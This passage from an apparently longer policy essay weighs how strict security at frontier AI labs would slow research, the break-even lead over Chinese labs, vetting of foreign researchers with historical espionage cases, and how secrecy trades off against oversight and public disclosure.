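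A sealed network would slow researchers down. They would need approval to bring in a new program, run certain experiments or take results out. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and would not hear about other teams' failed attempts. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, would be especially hampered, because the data they need can reveal a lot about the weights. If a lab also stopped staff from using its newest models as assistants, research would slow much more than it would have in 2024, since Anthropic now estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development.

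A lock-down could slow safety research more than other research, because much of it consists of testing the most capable model available, and a lock-down limits how many people have access to that model. This is a problem for people who want secure labs so that companies can slow down, since they accept later model releases but need safety work to continue at full speed. A lab can reduce the problem by exempting safety work from some restrictions. Anthropic requires a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve its successors, but the wait does not apply to work on security, alignment and safety.

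The only firm figure comes from Anthropic, which delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Six weeks is 11.5% of a year, close to Aschenbrenner's 10%, but smaller experiments continued, and keeping out spies was only part of the purpose. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". He also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models inside and outside the company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

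The slowdown has to be weighed against the extra lead it buys. Suppose rules slow American research by a fraction *s* for *T* months. American labs then end up *s* × *T* months behind where they would have been, so the rules widen the lead only if they delay Chinese labs by more than that. The table gives the delay needed to break even:

| Slowdown | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
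|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 25% | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Chinese labs trail US labs by about six and a half months, though their computing power alone would suggest about 13. If spies, rather than distillation, accounted for the whole difference, a perfect lock-down would delay Chinese labs by six and a half months, enough to justify a 25% slowdown at US labs for just over two years. If spies accounted for only a quarter of the difference, which fits the public evidence better, even a 10% slowdown would outweigh the benefit after 16 months.

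This calculation leaves out two things that favour a lock-down. Chinese labs that follow American ones would slow down somewhat when the Americans did. More importantly, it includes only the gradual leaking of methods, whereas the theft of an automated researcher might wipe out the whole lead at once. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead just before an intelligence explosion, and six months of strict security cuts the chance of such a theft from 50% to 10%. That would save 2.4 months of lead on average, while a 25% slowdown in research over the same period would lose 1.5 months.

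Strict rules are therefore much easier to justify for a short period near AGI than for years beforehand. But a lab can't build secure data centres in the last six months, so it has to build them early even if it starts working under the full rules late. This is the argument for the Task Force's approach. Staff would still need some practice beforehand because, as Aschenbrenner argued, a lab loses more time when the rules change suddenly than when they change gradually.

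A slowdown also hurts a company more than it hurts the country, because its American rivals can overtake it. Amodei now asks Congress for binding rules on all frontier developers. His proposals include protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets, acting more strictly against distillation, and ending remote access to data centres from China, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

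### Researchers from abroad

Many of the people who would have to work under these rules are not American. Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of the labs' technical staff were not US citizens, perhaps including some in positions that nobody else could fill. She stressed that her numbers were informal, including her impression that around 70% of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were East Asian. That figure describes ethnicity, not citizenship, and many of those people may be Americans, so a security policy based on it could suspect the wrong people.

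The hiring limits that Coxon suggests would resemble those in the aerospace industry, according to NDTV. The details would determine whom they exclude. American export rules for military technology generally let companies share it with permanent residents as well as citizens, whereas security clearances normally go only to citizens. A lab under the export rules could keep a Chinese researcher with a green card, but under a clearance rule it would have to move that person to other work.

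Earlier American campaigns against Chinese espionage harmed a number of innocent scientists:

- In 1950 the government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, because it suspected him of communist ties. It restricted his movements for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.
- In 1999 prosecutors brought 59 charges against Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. He then pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling secret data, and the judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.
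- From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which was meant to catch economic spies. It also charged academics with hiding ties to China. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

Qian's case is the most worrying one for AI labs. The United States suspected him of helping a rival and ended up handing him to it. Employees who leave a lab take their knowledge of how it trains its models with them, and Chinese companies already try to hire such people back. A sudden ban on Chinese nationals would therefore leak some of the secrets it was meant to protect.

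Monitoring everyone equally is fairer but still produces many false alarms. In a hypothetical lab with 2,300 employees, two of them spies, a test that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 115 innocent people and probably both spies. Whenever spies are rare, most of the people flagged will be innocent. A lab can tolerate these errors if it treats a flag as a reason to look more closely, but if it dismisses everyone flagged, it will lose far more good researchers than spies.

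Defenders of vetting can fairly answer that the danger is real. Linwei Ding stole from Google, and Anthropic has caught applicants lying about who they are. Checking applicants' identities is a small burden and doesn't depend on their nationality. Thiergart wants companies to go further than they do now without copying government clearances, which she considers too slow. She would welcome anybody who wants to be on "Team USA" and can pass new checks designed for the industry. Her approach seems better than a ban, though no one has shown that faster checks would catch a trained agent. Labs would still depend on limiting what each employee can access.

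### Secrecy and oversight

Hiding a lab's work from spies also hides it from people who might object to it. Aschenbrenner himself complained to OpenAI's board about security and shared a safety document with outside researchers. Under the regime he later proposed, an employee who did the same might be prosecuted, not just disciplined at work.

He could reply that complaining to the board and sharing the document were different acts, and that a good law would protect the first while punishing leaks of real secrets. That is reasonable, but someone has to decide what counts as a real secret, and a lab that dislikes a complaint has an incentive to define the term broadly. Staff would need to be able to report legally to someone outside the company who has the right to see everything.

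Embedded evaluators, independent people who work inside a lab with access much like an employee's, might provide this. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some, and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, has called for all developers to give independent evaluators access to their internal systems. Each evaluator is one more person who could steal something, but a lab already trusts hundreds of employees, so a few vetted outsiders add little to the risk.

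Public scrutiny is harder to preserve, because the public can't be vetted. In August Anthropic corrected a February report that had rated the risk from its models as very low. It now considers that the risk was low rather than very low, because the report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate the models' answers. Journalists could report the correction only because the company publishes these assessments. If the government had classified the models, as Arnold proposed for the most dangerous ones, the mistake might have stayed secret.

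In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, though American officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

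Publishing the methods would have let any criminal or intelligence service use them. Keeping them secret leaves the knowledge with two companies and one government, and the NSA itself collects other countries' communications. Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are or check that nobody is exploiting them. The companies did tell the public what it most needed to know: the weaknesses exist, newer standards don't share them, and everyone should switch. A lab can protect the details of how to build a system, as Aschenbrenner wanted, and still tell the public what the system can do.

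Government secrecy would concentrate power much more than company secrecy does. Today several competing companies, their investors and many employees know roughly what the best models can do. Under the Project, only a few hundred researchers and the officials above them would know, and they would also control the system. Aschenbrenner answers that a private chief executive shouldn't command a superintelligence either, and that the state at least has courts, elections and a chain of command. That answer is weaker if judges, voters and most members of Congress don't know what the Project has built. The nuclear-style chain of command that Harris and Harris propose would also work only if someone outside it could find out when people ignored the rules.

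### Measures that most sides could accept

Kannegieter, Futerman, Hanania, Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner agree on very little about AGI, but none of them objects to a better-defended company. Several measures would cost mostly money, and little research time:

- Labs could keep the weights of their best models on restricted clusters and off researchers' laptops.
- They could check the identity and background of everyone they hire, including contractors, and apply the same rules to every nationality.
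- They could limit the details of an unpublished method to the people who need them, perhaps dozens at a lab, without separating every team from every other.
- They could tell the government promptly about any break-in, which OpenAI did not do in 2023.
- They could give outside reviewers full access to their security and publish the level that the reviewers find.

Anthropic has announced versions of the first two, and labs have begun the third. The group would disagree again over isolating all research, requiring government clearances and fortifying data centres against a great power. Hendrycks and colleagues would oppose SL5 even if it were free, because it would weaken deterrence.

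Publishing a lab's security level would inform customers, investors and Congress, who can't test it themselves. A lab might object that this would also tell spies where to attack, but a state can find that out by trying. With a published review, the public wouldn't have had to rely on two unnamed people to learn that the labs were at about SL3.
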